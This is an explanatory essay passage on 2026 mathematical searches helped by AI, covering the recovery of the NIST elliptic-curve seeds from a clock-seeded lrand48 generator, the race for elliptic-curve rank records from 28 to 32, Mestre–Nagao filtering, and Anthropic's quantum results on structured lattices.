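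Bloom hoped that solving the easier Erdős problems would leave a core of difficult ones that marked the limits of current knowledge. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the status of 111 problems on his site changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had settled some of these years earlier. The remaining problems are hard for the people and programs that have tried them. Some may need irreducible search, but failed attempts alone cannot show which. By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved in six months of 2026, more than from 1992 through 2025.

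## Two elliptic-curve searches of 2026

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are fixed numbers. A simple rule combines any two points to give another. Cryptographers use curves on which this rule is easy to apply but very hard to reverse, while number theorists ask how many points are needed to generate all the rest. In 2026 AI helped to settle an old puzzle about the cryptographic curves and to break a record that number theorists had pursued for decades. The two searches differed in how much a failed attempt revealed about where to look next.

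The puzzle concerned a set of curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. They have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Each b is derived from a published 160-bit string, called a seed, using a scrambling procedure called a hash function. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that nearly any b should be safe, but that someone could in principle pick one that weakens the encryption, and that the NSA had put a backdoor into a different standard.

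### Guessing the input of a hash function

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-1, the hash function used for these curves, produces 160 bits, and changing a single letter of the input changes about half of them. A guess that is wrong by one letter therefore matches the target in about 80 bits, no more than a random guess would. A policy can try the likeliest guesses first, but it can't use a failed guess to find a better one, because the failure rules out only that guess.

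Jerry Solinas of the NSA had recalled making the seeds by hashing a humorous English sentence, which he could no longer remember. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his suggestion that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Six words, each chosen from 2,000, make 6.4 × 10¹⁹ possible sentences, and a computer testing ten billion a second would need about 200 years to try them all. Punctuation, capital letters and the counter that Solinas thought he had added would multiply the total. Among equally plausible sentences, the search is close to Newell and Simon's case of solutions scattered at random.

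Guessing the input of a hash can still work when the input is predictable. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of an Anthropic paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it in advance. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes how Michael DeBono recovered the title by having two language models guess every plausible title. To find the 16-word title within a billion guesses, a policy can have only about 30 bits of uncertainty about it, or fewer than two bits per word. That would be hopeless for a random string of words, but technical titles follow strong conventions, and rumours had already revealed the subject.

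The people looking for Solinas's sentence had plausible candidates too, and they had the testimony of the person who made the seeds. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. But no such sentence existed, so neither faster computers nor better guesses about NSA humour would have helped.

### A random number generator started from the clock

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, which solved it in under half an hour. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee left the story of the sentence out of the prompt. Earlier attempts, some by Anthropic's own staff, had started from that story. It is hard to tell from a single run whether Claude succeeded because the story was left out.

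Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, sets out Anthropic's account of the method:

1. Claude guessed that the seeds were the direct output of a random number generator from a standard programming library of the 1990s.
2. It wrote a program to look for traces of such generators. In some seeds, every 32-bit section began with a zero. One seed would do this by chance one time in 32, but Anthropic put the odds of the whole pattern at 1 in 5,810. A common generator called lrand48 produces exactly this pattern, because its outputs have only 31 bits.
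3. Claude worked out the generator's internal state, a 48-bit number, from the bits in the seeds.
4. It ran the generator backwards to its starting state, which turned out to encode the date and time.

The third step is possible because the generator is so simple. It computes each new state from the last by

new state = (a × old state + c) mod 2⁴⁸

where a and c are fixed, public numbers. Each step contributed one byte to the seeds of the curves described here, so a 20-byte seed gives 160 bits of evidence about 48 unknown bits. An established method called LLL can solve for the state from such fragments. The fourth step works because a is odd, which means that each state has exactly one predecessor.

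In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the answer with a separately written program. The program starts the generator from a given second, takes 20 bytes at a time and tests whether each string yields a valid curve. Six clock readings from 1997 and 1998 account for ten published seeds. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, is the 1,842nd string in a run that began at 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. A coincidence is virtually impossible, because the generator has only 2⁴⁸ states and each seed has 160 bits.

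### How much was left to enumerate

There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit seeds. Knowing the generator reduces them to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. Knowing that it started from the clock in 1997 or 1998 leaves 63 million starting points. In the longest run Valsorda lists, the published seed is the 7,026th string, so allowing 10,000 strings per starting point gives 6.3 × 10¹¹ candidates. An ordinary computer could generate them all and compare them with the published seeds within a day.

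Cook describes the discovery as mostly brute force, with some cleverness in choosing the possibilities, though he calls that choice a kind of brute force at a higher level. The numbers support this split between cleverness and brute force, since nobody could have enumerated anything useful before choosing the right kind of process. Most of the remaining enumeration was also avoidable. LLL calculated the state, so Claude did not have to try every second of two years. Valsorda's check did retrace the original search, one string at a time. This takes minutes with current software, but in 1997 the same calculations were at the limit of what was possible.

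The same count bears on the suspicion of a backdoor, because anyone who wanted a weak curve would have had to search for a seed that produced one. One hypothetical method needed 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Valsorda calculates that a free choice of any second in 1997 or 1998, and of any of the first 16 suitable curves in each run, would have given barely 30 bits, or about a trillionth of the choices that method needed. Valsorda's reconstruction doesn't explain why the NSA skipped about half of the valid seeds. The 876th string in the P-256 run, for instance, would also have worked.

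### Rank

Number theorists study the rational points on elliptic curves, which are the points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 4x + 1 passes through (0, 1) and (2, 1). The line through these points meets the curve once more, at (−2, 1), and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives (−2, −1). Repeating these steps can produce new rational points endlessly. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed, along with a finite set of other points, to reach every rational point in this way. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

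Noam Elkies made a large advance in 2006. As Quanta Magazine recounts, Elkies cut a surface of a type called K3 into slices, each of them an elliptic curve, and found one of rank at least 28. The previous record was 24. A much simpler family shows why it helps to look at slices of a surface. Replace the 4 in the curve above with t², so that the equation becomes

y² = x³ − t²x + 1

Every value of t gives a different curve, and together the curves form a surface. Each curve passes through (0, 1) and (t, 1), and these points are independent for all but a few values of t, so nearly every curve has rank at least 2 before any search begins. A record attempt uses a family with far more independent points built in, then looks for rare curves that have several extra ones.

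Blind enumeration would be useless here, because the two large coefficients of the current record curve have 71 and 106 digits, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁵ pairs of numbers up to that size. Choosing a good surface, and a good way to slice it, provides most of the guidance that a policy provides in a tree search.

### Filtering the candidates

Searching a curve for rational points takes a great deal of computation, so the usual practice is to run a cheap test on each candidate first:

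1. For each small prime p, count the solutions of the equation modulo p. Within a family this count depends only on the remainder when t is divided by p, so a program can work it out once and look it up afterwards.
2. Calculate how far the count falls short of the average, p + 1. Call this difference aₚ. It tends to be negative for curves of high rank, which have more solutions than usual.
3. Add up −aₚ × log p / p for all primes up to some limit L, and divide by log L. As L grows, mathematicians expect the result to approach the rank minus one half, though it does so slowly.
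4. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and search those for points.

This score is a Mestre–Nagao sum. Unlike a hash function's output, it can indicate which of two unsuccessful candidates came closer. A curve of rank 27 will usually score higher than one of rank 20, even though neither is a record. Counting the independent points already found on a curve also helps in deciding whether to continue.

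Neural networks can learn the same test. PulseAugur's *Transformer learns analytic number theory heuristic from elliptic curve data* describes a small network that sorted curves by rank with over 99% accuracy, using values derived from the counts for 128 primes. Researchers who examined the network found that its weights closely matched the Mestre–Nagao formula. The research institute IAIFI describes a related study that compared a convolutional network's predictions with Mestre–Nagao sums.

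Accuracy of that kind is less useful in a search for records than it sounds. If one candidate in a billion has the desired rank and a filter wrongly passes 1% of the rest, about ten million false positives remain for each real one. A stricter threshold removes more of them but risks discarding the curve the search is meant to find. The computationally intensive tests therefore remain a large part of the work.

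### From 29 to 32

The 2006 record lasted until August 2024. Two years later, three new records were set in about two months. Bischoff, in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell found the curves of rank at least 30 and 31 with an internal version of Claude, using a relatively simple prompt. Both know the field well. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists their curves as *curve #273* and *curve #302*, submitted three and a half days apart. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits the next curve to Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, and theHigherGeometer (2026) announced it on the social network Mathstodon on 17 October.

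| Date | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| by 17 October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

Anyone can check these records. Dujella's page lists 32 points, and a computer can quickly confirm that they lie on the curve and are independent. Proving that there is no 33rd independent point would require ruling out points that no search has reached. According to theHigherGeometer, the rank is exactly 32 if the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are both true.

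In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". There is a good case for that view. The AI-assisted searches used the technique that Elkies introduced 20 years earlier, the gains came one rank at a time, and Elkies's own team ended up with the record. The searches also brought mathematicians no closer to knowing whether ranks have a limit.

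On the other hand, the record rose by three in a few months after rising by one in 18 years. It is difficult to say how much of this came from Claude's judgement and how much from computing power or renewed interest among experts. As with OpenAI's October manuscripts, the finished results don't show how much was tried and rejected.

Once Claude had the right idea about how the NSA made the seeds, it needed little further work to solve the seed puzzle for good. In the rank race, by contrast, the productive idea was already public and left an enormous family of curves to search. Each new record needs more computation or a better family, and the answer to one search does not give the answer to the next.

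### What would show that no shortcut exists

If a searcher can only submit guesses and learn whether each is right, as with a lock whose codes are all equally likely, it is easy to prove that no method beats trying them one by one. This proof doesn't apply to SHA-1, which is a published procedure that anyone can study. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash with far less work than guessing would have taken, although this did not give them a way to recover an unknown input. A general proof that some functions are easy to compute and always hard to reverse would also show that P differs from NP, which is a major open problem in mathematics.

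Researchers therefore usually rely on weaker evidence. They may show that a shortcut for one problem would also solve a second problem that many people have tried to solve, so any confidence that the second is hard extends to the first. Or they may find that better guides and new methods all fail to beat a random ordering of the candidates. Repeated failure is a reason to suspect irreducibility in Wolfram's sense, but it also reflects the limits of the methods tried. For example, self-play networks did no better than chance at seven-heap Nim, even though the winning rule was published in 1901.

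The history of the rank record shows that a lack of progress can be misleading. After 2006, experts expected a run of new records, but none came for years. Quanta Magazine notes that one possible explanation was that ranks are limited and searchers were running out of curves to find. Later records showed that the limit was not 28, though they don't rule out a higher one.

Anthropic's results on lattices, published on 30 November 2026, are a stronger warning. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding the point nearest to a given location seems to become extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption standards depend on the problem being hard even for quantum computers. To keep their keys short, they use lattices with extra algebraic structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found a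 theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the standards.

For lattices of a certain kind, the work grows roughly as n to the power log n, where n measures the amount of structure. Ignoring constants, that is 2⁶⁴ when n is 256, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for a method that grows as 2ⁿ. These figures illustrate the rates of growth and are not estimates of the work an attack would take. In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes a qualification that Aaronson added after reading more. The work also grows exponentially with a second measure of the lattice's size, also called its rank, so the effect on real encryption depends heavily on whether anyone can reduce that exponential growth.

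Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, stresses that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. They do show that a problem specialists had trusted enough to build standards on contained a regularity nobody had known how to exploit. Aaronson worried about this in 2022 and asked why the designers did not accept longer keys in exchange for lattices with less structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The discovery is therefore a reason to doubt mainly problems with visible structure, and a weaker reason to doubt hash functions, whose designers try to leave no structure.
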